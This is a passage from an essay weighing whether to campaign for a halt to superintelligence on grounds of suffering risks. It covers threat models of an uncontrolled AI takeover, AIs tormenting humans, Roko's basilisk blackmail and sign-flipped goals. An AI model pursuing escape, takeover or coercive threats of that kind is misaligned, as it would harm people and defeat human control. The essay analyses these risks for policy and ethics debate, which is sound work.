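Colbourn answered that it wouldn't really be a pause if more groups were building AGI. He wanted a taboo so strong that as few people would work on AGI as now work on eugenics. St Jules pointed out that groups could catch up without breaking the rules. They could study existing research and build power stations and data centers, then start training as soon as the pause ended. Colbourn said that no realistic pause would end without a global consensus. St Jules asked what would happen if one country opted out and others followed, and whether we should trust the world's judgement of s-risks even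 if there was a consensus. Colbourn thought the superpowers could enforce the rules against everyone else. He conceded that we shouldn't trust the world's judgement, but said it would be far better than what we have now.

St Jules has the stronger argument about catching up. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would track new chips, but that wouldn't stop them from accumulating, and after twenty years many more countries might own enough to train a frontier model. But the leading Chinese company is already close behind the Americans, so a world with several powerful AIs is likely even without a halt. That makes his worry weaker than it would be if one developer were far ahead. A halt might add more powerful AIs, but it would also give researchers time to work out how to stop AIs from fighting.

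The comparison with eugenics is less encouraging than Colbourn suggests. The taboo on eugenics followed decades of forced sterilization and the crimes of the Nazis, and even then Sweden kept its sterilization laws until the 1970s. Giving up advanced AI might also make a country fall behind its rivals, which giving up eugenics does not.

Colbourn also criticized Vinding for treating the two kinds of worst case as equally urgent without justification. He argued that superintelligence would probably cause suffering on a much larger scale because it would be far more powerful than humanity. This is right if the alternative is humans without superintelligence. But Vinding worries about a future in which humans have superintelligence and do what they like with it, so the difference in power disappears.

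Colbourn's forecast weakens his argument about suffering. He told the symposium that he expected a single superintelligence to take over, that it would probably not be conscious, and that there was roughly a 90% chance it would kill us. Such an AI could still cause suffering as a side effect. But the most likely result would be a dead planet and an AI that feels nothing, which would be terrible but leave few victims to suffer. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, disagreed about consciousness and put the chance of many conscious AIs existing after an AI takeover at 80% or more. If he is right, a takeover could create huge numbers of new victims, and the case for a halt as a way to reduce suffering is much stronger.

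### Who would use the extra time?

Keeping options open is valuable only if somebody later chooses well. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* makes this point about survival in general. Most of the expected harm plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than we could today, so merely leaving the decision to whoever is in charge later has little value.

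This is a weaker objection to a halt than to simply hoping that humanity survives. During a halt, no superintelligence would be in charge. Politicians would make the decisions, and voters can remove them, campaigners can persuade them, and they will eventually die. MacAskill thinks humanity is quite a bit more likely to lock in its institutions this century than to go extinct, and one of the routes he describes is AGI that enforces a regime's rules and keeps its rulers alive forever. A halt would block that route while it lasted.

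Halting superintelligence might also create a risk of lasting suffering. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the critique Vinding refers readers to, Nora Belrose doubts that anyone could establish a global pause that achieved its advocates' aims. She adds that even a successful pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely. This is a serious objection for anyone concerned with suffering, since a cruel regime that nobody can overthrow is one of the main ways lasting human misery could come about.

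The risk that enforcing a halt would lead to a police state depends on what inspectors have to watch. At present they would mostly need access to large data centers and a few chip factories, which is intrusive for companies but barely affects anyone else. Inspectors have checked nuclear sites around the world for decades without needing a world government. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, so an enforcement agency would gradually have to watch smaller computers and more researchers. A ten-year halt seems unlikely to need anything like a police state, but a hundred-year halt might, unless research on better algorithms also slowed down.

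### Superintelligence as a remedy

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could prevent s-risks as well as cause them, which is a problem for anyone who wants a halt. It could in principle stop a rival AI from torturing simulated minds, or keep a distant colony from mistreating its inhabitants. It might also relieve ordinary suffering much sooner, by finding treatments for chronic pain or producing meat so cheaply that people would stop raising animals for it.

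During a halt, the suffering that superintelligence might have ended would continue. People directly cause more of this suffering through factory farming than in any other way. They slaughter more than 80 billion land animals each year, many of which have spent their lives in factory farms. At that rate, they would slaughter more than 800 billion during a ten-year halt. If a safe superintelligence would have closed the farms in its first year, the delay would allow an enormous amount of suffering.

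That is very uncertain, though. People already know how to end factory farming. As one participant in the symposium put it, doing so would cost something, and rich people aren't altruistic enough to pay. Superintelligence could lower that cost, which may be enough, but it could also make factory farming cheaper. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) lists the optimization of factory farms among possible misuses of AI, and warns that an AI faithful to society's present values might expand such farms and make them permanent. A halt need not delay other remedies very much, because governments could still regulate farms and researchers could still use existing AI to develop meat substitutes.

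*Factory farming in a cosmic future* concludes, very tentatively, that factory farming will by default continue as humans move into space. This seems unlikely at least in the early stages, because a base on Mars would be short of water, space and labour, and raising animals is a wasteful way to produce food. If most of our descendants are digital, they won't need meat. The more worrying possibility is that they will treat other digital minds as badly as we treat chickens. Tyler John, an AI researcher at the symposium, expects that people will by default spend much of the universe's energy on copies of themselves or on "digital slaves". He still gives s-risks a low priority because he thinks suffering will account for only a very small part of what our descendants do with that energy.

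Someone who takes astronomical numbers seriously will conclude that the present suffering prolonged by a delay hardly counts against a halt. Suppose an s-risk would be as bad as a million years of the world's present suffering, which is probably modest by Sotala and Gloor's definition. Suppose also that superintelligence has a 30% chance of ending present suffering at once. A ten-year halt would then add three years of present suffering on average, but it would still reduce expected suffering overall if it lowered the chance of the s-risk by more than three in a million.

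By the same calculation, if a halt encouraged conflict or tyranny and so *raised* the probability of that s-risk by three in a million, the extra harm would equal all the harm done by the delay. Nobody can estimate effects that small, so on this view the conclusion depends on a guess about whether a halt raises or lowers the risk. Ignoring such tiny probabilities is easier to defend, but then the animals now in factory farms count for a great deal, and a promising chance to free them would be a real argument against delay.

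### Suffering-focused AI governance

In 2025 and 2026, the groups that care most about suffering mostly asked for things other than a halt. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field of that name, which would study how laws, institutions and norms for AI could reduce suffering most effectively. Researchers would look for the problems that matter most, that people can do something about and that others neglect. They would also ask whether existing proposals, which usually aim at goals such as national security or preventing extinction, would reduce suffering or could be changed to do so.

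The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* describes slowing or pausing AI development as a popular idea that raises "difficult questions". The center is almost as wary of technical work on alignment, because an AI that does what its makers intend is also easier to misuse. It suggests instead building up the new field and funding neglected research, such as work on whether artificial minds could suffer and how to get AI systems to cooperate. But it adds that AI is moving fast and that people should be ready to act more directly if necessary.

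Leighton and Veldran also do not call for a halt. They want policymakers and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. They think others overlook the risk of an AI that nobody controls but that works exactly as intended, with values that give little weight to suffering. They argue that matching AI to society's current values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment".

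Much of what they fear, including workplace surveillance, autonomous weapons and products that exploit addiction, is already possible without superintelligence, and a halt would not stop it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's proposals on animals, which include bans on some kinds of AI-assisted factory farming, also address harms that a halt would not stop. The center notes that European Union law already requires policymakers to pay full regard to animals' welfare as sentient beings. It would like the EU's AI Act to reflect this by covering risks to animals in mandatory assessments and banning AI that directly makes them suffer. These measures could pass with or without a halt, and they would be useful during one.

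The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers narrower projects because a broad intervention changes many things about the future at once, any of which might turn out badly. A halt is about as broad as an intervention can be, while research on AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict or near misses changes much less. But this research only helps if the companies building superintelligence use the results, and in a race they may not have time to.

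It makes some sense to divide the work between campaigning for a halt and researching the worst outcomes. MacAskill told the symposium that preventing extinction has huge potential support because people don't want to die. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. He calculated that, at that value, Americans together should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Others reasonably objected that officials designed the figure for much smaller decisions. But his contrast holds without the figure, because almost nobody is interested in, for example, making the future somewhat less bad after a misaligned AI has killed us. A campaign for a halt can recruit from everyone who wants to live, while research on the worst outcomes has to rely on the few people who already care about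 them.

### Which assumptions favour a halt?

Let *U* be the suffering to expect if superintelligence escapes human control, and *C* the suffering to expect if people control it. Suppose that a temporary halt lowers the chance of escape from *p* to *p*′, and that superintelligence arrives anyway once the halt ends. The halt then reduces expected suffering by

$$(p - p') \times (U - C).$$

If *C* is as large as *U*, the expression is zero, however much safety research people do during the halt. If *C* is larger, the halt makes things worse. The temporary halt also achieves little if *p* is already small, as it would be if AI were easy to align.

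The table uses invented numbers. Suffering in a world that never builds superintelligence is set at 1, and a temporary halt is assumed to lower the chance of escape from 80% to 40%.

| Assumption | *U* | *C* | No halt | Temporary halt | Permanent halt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People use superintelligence to end suffering | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 1 |
| Control makes no difference | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
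| People would be worse than an uncontrolled AI | 100 | 150 | 110 | 130 | 1 |
| An uncontrolled AI kills everyone and creates no new victims | 0 | 100 | 20 | 60 | 1 |

A temporary halt looks best in the first row, where superintelligence is also most useful as a remedy. Hope for a cure is therefore a reason to wait until the cure is safe, provided that waiting makes it safer. In the last row, which resembles Colbourn's forecast, a temporary halt triples the suffering because it replaces some futures in which everyone is dead with futures in which people are alive and some of them suffer. The table counts only suffering, and someone who reasoned only this way might conclude that extinction is preferable.

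St Jules's worry about conflict matters most when control makes little difference. If the extra groups at the frontier raised suffering by a fifth after a temporary halt, the figure in the first row would rise from 40 to 48, still well below 80. The figure in the second row would rise from 100 to 120, making the halt a mistake.

A permanent halt looks good in every row of the table, but only on the assumption that it works and that life without superintelligence stays roughly as it is. A civilization could conceivably spread suffering through space without superintelligence, and a tyranny that enforced the halt could be much worse than 1. Nobody can guarantee that a halt would be permanent. An attempted halt beats no halt if its chance of lasting forever is above about 16% in the third row, or about 68% in the fourth, which seems far too high to expect.

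The two best-known proposals therefore have very different implications for suffering. The Sanders and Casar ban is nominally permanent, while the Future of Life Institute's statement would let development resume once it was safe, controllable and popular. A superintelligence that obeyed a sadist could count as controllable. Campaigners who want a halt to prevent suffering should probably ask for a further condition, such as credible limits on what the owners of a superintelligence may do to the people, animals and artificial minds in their power.

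## What wrong conclusions might listeners draw?

Someone who accepts that superintelligence could cause terrible suffering may still not conclude that governments should halt its development. Some listeners will misunderstand the warning, and others will understand it but decide that extinction would be a mercy, or that their own country should build superintelligence first. Nobody seems to have tested how ordinary people interpret warnings about suffering risks, so the evidence comes from online debates, press coverage and how scholars use the term.

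### Whose suffering?

The simplest misunderstanding is that the warning is about harm AI already does, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide. Some of the literature makes this mistake easier. Leighton and Veldran, for example, count human misuse of AI among their "AI-driven suffering risks", and some of that misuse is happening now. A listener who understands "suffering risks" this way will probably ask for safer chatbots, which is reasonable but does nothing to stop superintelligence.

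Another listener may think the AI systems themselves are the victims. That concern has its own proposal for a moratorium. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Metzinger, a German philosopher, argues in three steps:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
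2. Conscious machines might suffer, and they might one day far outnumber humans. The result could be an "explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast amount of experience that the machines would avoid if they could. Without a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, nobody can calculate this risk, and the damage could be irrevocable.
3. Governments should therefore ban the research for now and fund work that would reduce our ignorance. Depending on what researchers learn, the ban could end early or continue after 2050.

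He thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself that makes it experience pain as its own, has some states that feel bad, and cannot recognise that its self-model is only a model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) infers that engineers who could reliably prevent any one of these conditions would remove the risk of artificial suffering.

Metzinger's proposed moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, or artificial consciousness, would not remove the risk to people. A superintelligence that felt nothing would comply with it and could still torture humans. The moratorium would also forbid a conscious robot no cleverer than a mouse, which a halt to superintelligence would allow. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, a 2024 reply, objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence don't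 need to settle that dispute if their concern is human suffering.

Scholars often discuss the two concerns together. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) cites Metzinger alongside Sotala and Gloor in a passage on the suffering of artificial agents. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) uses "AI suffering risk" to mean the suffering of machines, and says the amount could be astronomical. It also assumes that a general moratorium on AI research is currently infeasible. Someone who looked up a phrase that a campaign uses often could easily find this paper and conclude that experts on the subject had already dismissed a halt.

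Concern for machines can also justify delay. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine that governments respond to AI disasters in the 2030s by banning models more advanced than the best one from 2030. Decades later, a company creates Emma, an emulation of a human brain, which the ban doesn't cover. To make her safe, the company deceives her, erases her memories and makes her afraid of forbidden thoughts, over the equivalent of billions of years of experience. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay such systems until they have resolved the ethical problems, but a halt that limits only the size of AI models would not protect Emma.

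### Astronomical suffering and human pain

People also use the term sometimes for suffering on a cosmic scale and sometimes for the pain of many humans. LessWrong defines s-risks as risks of astronomical suffering in the far future, but the posts it lists under that definition include Miller's and one about the probability of s-risks to "contemporary humans".

If an AI tormented everyone now alive for the rest of their natural lives, it would be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, yet it might not meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk. Metzinger cites a figure of about 108 billion humans who have ever lived. If they lived for 30 years on average, that makes about 3.2 trillion years of human life. An AI would have to torment everyone now alive for about 400 years to fill that many years with pain, not counting the animals that have suffered over hundreds of millions of years.

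Campaigners can switch between the two meanings without noticing. They may say "astronomical" to show how much is at stake, then talk about a listener's own children to make the danger vivid.

### Film villains and hell

A listener who hears that an AI might torture people will probably imagine one that hates them. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He puts more weight on the power superintelligence would confer and on how much easier it would make dangerous technologies.

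Warnings about torment make it harder to avoid the idea of a malicious AI, because listeners will want to know why an AI would torment people. In Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a computer keeps the last five humans alive because it hates them. Yudkowsky uses the title as shorthand for the worst outcomes and notes that they require an AI that specifically seeks them out. A campaigner can reply that the cruelty could come from a human owner, or that suffering could be a side effect or be used as a threat. These explanations all take longer than "it hates us", which is the version most likely to appear in a headline.

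Comparing the danger to hell suggests that the victims deserve their fate and could save themselves by repenting. It may also remind listeners of the many preachers who have wrongly predicted the end of the world. Campaigners can avoid both associations by not using the word "hell".

### Roko's basilisk

In the best-known story about AI and torment, Roko's basilisk, an AI torments people deliberately. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a benevolent superintelligence would want to exist as soon as possible because it could do so much good. It might therefore commit itself to punishing people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to reduce them. Anyone who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to give the money. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so merely hearing the argument supposedly put them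 in danger. For that reason, the idea was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains how a threat from the future is supposed to work. Suppose Alice can read the source code of Bob, a program that will run only after she chooses whether to leave him money. The code shows that Bob will reward her if she does and harm her if she doesn't, so she has a reason to pay before he runs. On the standard theory of rational choice, Bob would not carry out the threat, because harming Alice can't change what she did. Roko relied on a different theory, proposed by Yudkowsky. On that theory, Bob considers that Alice's choice depends on her prediction of his, so he might have a reason to carry out the threat.

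Most readers rejected the argument, and there are several good reasons to do so:

- Once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and gains it nothing.
- The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out. They would need detailed knowledge of its workings to be sure it wasn't bluffing, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody on Earth has that knowledge.
- People who firmly ignore this kind of blackmail give the AI no reason to attempt it.
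- An AI that tortured people for giving too little to charity would not be benevolent.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He thought Roko's version was wrong, but he didn't want people spreading ideas that might harm whoever heard them. The ban made the basilisk famous. Outsiders assumed that LessWrong's members believed in it, and in 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. *FOTO Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, in the Croatian tabloid 24sata, tells readers that reading about it has made them targets.

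Miller cites the basilisk as evidence that pain holds people's attention. Its fame shows that a story about AI torture can spread widely, but much of the attention came from the ban on discussing it. Gwern, a longtime member of LessWrong, reported that only a few people there took the idea very seriously.

The story also lost its original point. Roko meant it as a reason never to build such an AI, but editors at the website RationalWiki thought he was promoting one. In the popular version, the only way to be safe is to help build the AI. A campaign that uses the fear of torment to stop people from building superintelligence could be misread in the same way.

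Journalists can also use the basilisk to make anyone who worries about AI look ridiculous. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) begins with it and calls the people who like to discuss it "the most exhausting humans who ever lived".

### Extinction as the lesser evil

Some listeners will understand the warning correctly and decide that extinction would be better. They need only believe that lasting torment is worse than death and that it is likely enough to outweigh the good futures.

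In the forum debate that Tremlett hosted, one participant wrote that nonexistence is preferable to intense suffering. Another, John Salter, thought the far future looked bad on average, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Greg Colbourn asked why people shouldn't then work to make extinction *more* likely. Salter said it would be hard to do so without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. Michael St Jules pointed out that one could still try to persuade others to stop working against extinction. A campaign for a halt could lose supporters to such persuasion.

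The leader's wager leads to the same conclusion. It works on a leader who values torture at −5,000, an ordinary old age at 20 and dying soon at 0. He would rather die soon than live on with more than about a 0.4% chance of torture. If a halt left a 0.5% chance, he would prefer dying soon to the halt. A campaign that persuaded people to fear torture this much could make some of them indifferent to survival.

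The best reply is that an effective halt would prevent superintelligence from causing either death or torment while it lasted, so nobody has to choose between them. Extinction also might not end suffering. An AI that killed everyone could create new victims, and another participant in the debate noted that wild animals could go on suffering for millions of years. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that people with many different ethical views can agree on "non-extinctionist" ways to reduce s-risks. That argument won't persuade someone who thinks the future will be bad on balance, but it gives that person a reason to work with people who disagree.

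### Near misses

A technically minded listener may conclude that partly successful safety research is worse than none, because it could lead to a near miss, an AI with almost the right goals. Brian Tomasik gives two examples on his website, Reducing Suffering. In "SignFlip", which he hopes is unrealistic, an AI's goals are reversed, and it makes the universe as bad as possible. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it gets their brains slightly wrong, and they live with depression, anxiety or other mental illnesses.

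A small error can produce the opposite of what someone intended. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. Charles Delavan replied that it was "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". As Tomasik points out, a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

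Yudkowsky's safeguard of keeping a complete description of human values out of an AI follows from a principle he calls hyperexistential separation, which is to stay as far as possible from any design that could cause a fate worse than death. If an AI maximises such a description, *V*, a single sign error could make it maximise −*V* instead. A blackmailer could also use *V* to work out which threat would be most effective against the AI. People could instead train an early AI on examples that give death and fates worse than death the same label, so that it doesn't learn the difference.

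He also considers adding a decoy. Engineers could make the AI believe that the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. If its goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with such papers instead of torment. But a clever AI would realise that the decoy was the only reason anyone would make these papers, and would leave the decoy out of its successors.

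Separation conflicts with one obvious way of following Miller's rule against AI that can cause sustained suffering, which is to teach an AI in detail what torment is so that it can avoid causing any. Tomasik roughly calculates that if the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering an AI could create, telling the AI to minimise suffering would do more harm than good once the chance of that goal being reversed exceeded one in a million. He doesn't treat this as a firm conclusion. He thinks it is probably good for people to care about suffering, but he is less sure about trying to write that concern into an AI.

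None of this proves that a near miss is worse than a complete miss. Tomasik notes that an AI with no regard for humans would simulate creatures in agony if that were useful, while one with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst torture. He is unsure which is more dangerous overall, and suggests that research into avoiding near misses is a better use of effort than simply increasing or reducing alignment research.

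A halt would prevent both kinds of failure while it lasted, but it could end at a bad time. Tomasik expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as alignment research progresses. Suppose researchers have solved a share *x* of the problem and the risk is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). Going from 10% solved to 50% raises that figure from 0.09 to 0.25, and it stays above 0.09 until they have solved 90%. Nobody knows the real shape of the curve, but if it looks anything like this, a halt that ended halfway through the research would make a near miss more likely than no halt.

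### Racing a cruel rival

The fear of torment can also make listeners want to build superintelligence first, if they believe that somebody will build it soon anyway and that someone crueller would probably control it otherwise. Sotala and Gloor's hope that superintelligence could also prevent s-risks gives these listeners another reason, since the winner of the race might protect everyone else.

Even people who work on AI risk find it hard to weigh these dangers. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, includes an October 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. He worries about AIs taking over the world but also about "the wrong humans" doing so, and he thinks reducing one danger can increase the other. In another interview, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says that a few AI developers would be easier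 to coordinate and regulate than many, but that giving small groups enormous power has usually turned out badly.

Fear of the worst outcome can also be a reason to oppose a halt. The computer scientist Mark Miller has debated Yudkowsky on this point. According to a summary published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Miller thinks a ban would make it more likely that a single superintelligence ends up in control, which he considers the greatest danger.

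One reply is that racing makes the worst outcomes more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that developers in a race have little incentive to take precautions against unlikely disasters, because these don't improve an AI's ordinary performance. Suppose that without a race the chance of disaster is 10% if your side builds superintelligence and 20% if a rival does, and that racing raises these figures to 25% and 30%. Winning the race would then carry a higher risk (25%) than letting the rival build superintelligence without a race (20%).

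Neither side gains by stopping alone, because once the race is on, winning still lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points. A campaign that warns of a cruel ruler therefore has to explain how a halt would bind that ruler too, or some listeners will reasonably conclude that they should race.

### A supporter of a halt who prefers to warn of extinction

The March 2025 debate also included a rare direct comment on which framing to use. Alistair Stewart strongly disagreed that preventing extinction should take priority over improving the future, and Colbourn asked how this fitted with supporting PauseAI. Stewart answered on 19 March that the main reason to support it was to reduce intense suffering caused by powerful AI, and that preventing extinction was a much smaller reason.

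Stewart nevertheless thought that campaigners should use the risk of extinction as their argument for a moratorium. This argument would communicate the danger to the public more effectively, and it would be less likely to backfire in the way that worries suffering-focused people at groups such as the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Stewart gave no evidence for either claim and didn't specify the backfire. The center's guide describes several:

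- People who simply try to minimise suffering may overestimate how well they can predict the results, and do something counterproductive.
- Promoting suffering-focused views may lead people with other values to promote theirs in response, so that both sides waste their effort.
- People who come to care about more kinds of minds may create more of them, some with miserable lives. A near-miss AI that cared about more kinds of minds could also have more victims.
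- Progress on alignment could make near misses more likely, or give a malevolent person control of an obedient AI.

The first of these seems most relevant to a public campaign, and it is the one that warnings of extinction most clearly avoid. Someone who fears extinction is unlikely to conclude that it would be a relief. But warnings of extinction can also encourage a race, as Coxon's account of his colleagues at Anthropic shows.

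Stewart's comment is one person's opinion, but it deserves some weight because someone who cares mainly about suffering would presumably like to campaign on it. The comment also fits the guide's advice that people promoting suffering-focused ethics should be careful and nuanced, which is difficult on a placard.

### Would careful wording help?

A campaign that wanted to mention suffering could say something like this:

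> Companies are racing to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody knows how to control it, and it could kill us all. People might instead survive and live in terrible pain for a very long time, though this is probably less likely. It could happen even if the AI did not hate us, for example if a cruel ruler controlled it. We want to prevent both outcomes. We ask every government, including our rivals, to stop anyone from building superintelligence and to let inspectors check that work has stopped in every country. Nobody should start again without showing that the AI would be safe and that no one could use it for cruelty.

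This makes clear that the victims are people and that the campaign wants them to live. It explains where the cruelty might come from and requires rivals to stop too. If governments strictly enforce the final condition, it rules out restarting with an AI that is only nearly safe.

Even careful definitions can fail to prevent confusion. In Tremlett's debate, a footnote to the question defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so a world in which AI killed every human but itself survived might not count. The participants were interested enough in the future of humanity to discuss it in their spare time, yet one thought the footnote changed the meaning so much that he ignored it, and another wrongly suspected a fellow participant of voting the wrong way round. Commenters on *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* similarly discussed whether "x-risk" already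 covers s-risks or whether they needed another word.

A newspaper may quote only the sentence about terrible pain. A listener who thinks inspections would fail may still want to race, because no wording can make a rival trustworthy. Leaving out artificial minds makes the statement easier to understand but omits the main concern of some people who work on s-risks.

Campaigners could test the suffering-risk argument by asking a few hundred people who don't follow AI to read it and then write down who might suffer, what would cause it and what governments should do. If many answered that their own country should build superintelligence first, the campaign would do better to leave suffering out.

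## Is it manipulative to argue from fear of suffering?

A warning can be manipulative even if everyone understands it. Miller is open to this charge because he thinks extinction is the more likely danger but recommends talking about pain because it persuades better. Philosophers developed their theories of manipulation mainly for advertising, medicine, politics and personal relationships, and seem not to have applied them to campaigns against superintelligence.

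### What counts as manipulation

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. A campaign that uses only facts and sound arguments can do that too, so manipulation must involve something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man, Irving, who has failed to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons, and lists ten things he might try next. He could nag her, make her feel guilty or threaten to sulk. He could also heighten one of her fears about her plan until she gives it up, which closely resembles using fear of suffering to argue against building superintelligence. But whether a tactic on the list is manipulative can depend on the details, and the main theories differ on which details matter.

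One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. If that means skipping thought altogether, as people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising does, none of Irving's tactics would count. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a looser version, in which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. A still looser version counts every influence that isn't rational, which is too broad because it would make dressing up for a job interview manipulative.

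Moti Gorin thinks manipulation need not bypass reason. In one of his examples, a politician puts biblical references into his speeches so that religious conservatives will think he is like them and vote for him. The politician is relying on these voters to reason. Gorin thinks the fault in manipulation is that the manipulator deliberately influences people in a way that fails to track reasons.

Many philosophers think of manipulation as a kind of trickery, a view that Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls the most influential. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to make people's states of mind fall short of some ideal by giving them false beliefs, stirring emotions that don't suit the situation, or getting them to dwell on things that matter less to the choice. Claudia Mills describes manipulators as people who knowingly pass off bad reasons as good ones. Keith Dowding,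 who writes about democratic debate, wants persuaders to appeal only to reasons they themselves accept and emotions they share.

The view that manipulation is trickery doesn't explain nagging or peer pressure very well. Klenk thinks it fails where it matters most. He proposes instead that manipulators are negligent, in that they don't care whether their method shows people good reasons. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. They describe a patient who doubts that a drug is the best course but takes it anyway because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting.

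Someone who warns about superintelligence usually isn't pressuring anyone in this sense, because they aren't threatening to torment anyone themselves. A person who repeats the popular version of Roko's basilisk, and tells listeners that only helping to build the AI will protect them, comes much closer. A campaign that bought a list of people with anxiety or chronic pain and sent them its most frightening material would also come much closer. It would fit Joel Rudinow's definition of manipulation, which includes playing on someone's supposed weakness.

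Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation could cover every example. Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advises finding the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. People who complain about the suffering framing could have several features in mind. Three imaginary campaigners for a halt, Anna, Ben and Clara, help to separate them.

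### Anna, Ben and Clara

Anna fears astronomical suffering more than extinction and says so. She gives the reason that moves her and feels the fear she hopes others will feel, so she meets both of Dowding's conditions. She could still be wrong about the danger. Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna, judge a listener's state of mind by whether it is actually faulty, regardless of what the speaker thinks. By that standard, Anna might manipulate people by sincerely spreading an excessive fear. This seems too harsh, since it would count many honest mistakes as manipulation.

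Even a sincere speaker can be manipulative if she is careless. Marcia Baron argues that people who aim to get their way can manipulate others by being reckless about how they do it. Anna ought to check her facts and tell listeners when a conclusion depends on her values, such as her view of how much happiness makes up for suffering.

Ben thinks extinction is far more likely but leads with suffering because it moves people, which is close to what Miller proposes. His reason may still be a good one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance of lasting torment at 0.2% can still worry more about torment if they think it would be more than a hundred times as bad. On the trickery view, whether Ben is being manipulative depends on whether he weighs the risks this way himself. If the suffering argument alone would make him support a halt, he is sharing a reason he accepts, but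 if he privately considers it minor, he is drawing people's attention to something he thinks matters less.

Ben can choose an argument to suit his audience without manipulating them. A doctor who worries about lung cancer may tell a vain teenager that smoking stains teeth. This is true, and the teenager won't conclude that stains are the main reason doctors oppose smoking. But Ben's listeners know much less about superintelligence than the teenager knows about smoking. They will assume that a campaigner who begins with torment expects it to happen, and Ben can foresee this mistake and benefits from it. Some people in AI safety hold that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others is lying, whatever your intentions, and by that standard Ben is lying even though he says nothing false.

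He could correct most of this by saying, "I think it's more likely that we would all die, but I want to talk about something that could be even worse." If his argument stops persuading people once he adds this, it was persuading them because of the false belief. Miller at least makes the equivalent concession in print.

Like Ben, a campaigner who took Alistair Stewart's advice and warned of extinction while caring mainly about suffering would be leading with a secondary reason because it persuades people. This is less likely to mislead people, because they would come away with a roughly correct idea of what most campaigners expect. But the campaigner should still give their own main reason if asked.

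Clara describes torment in detail but leaves out its probability, which could decide the matter. In the leader's wager, waiting was the better choice at a 1% chance of torture, but racing was better at 0.1%. Her argument fits Massimo Renzo's theory of manipulation well. He thinks manipulators exploit our ability to reason, interfering with our efforts to respond to the reasons we have. Clara's listeners may reason sensibly from what she has told them and reach a conclusion they would reject if they knew the odds.

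A campaigner who describes extreme suffering without saying how likely it is might argue that nobody knows the odds. That is true, but she could say so, and add that several specialists think the worst outcomes are much less likely than extinction. Leaving this out is more excusable on a placard than in a half-hour speech. The same standard applies to people who describe everyone's death at length and never say how likely they think it is.

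Mentioning the probability in passing might not be enough. In an experiment published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid various risks. The typical answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the penalty was a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. The thought of the shock made people far less sensitive to the odds, so Clara could briefly mention the probability in her speech and expect many listeners to ignore it. An honest speech would give the odds early, compare them with the odds of extinction, and spend less time on the torment.

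### Does the cause excuse it?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who needs to find a bomb that a captured terrorist has hidden in a city. Manipulating the terrorist seems justified. One explanation is that manipulation always counts against an act, but saving many lives can outweigh it. Another is that manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and some situations remove that presumption entirely, as when a footballer feints to fool a defender. Campaigners who believe that everyone's life is at stake may feel they are in the interrogator's position.

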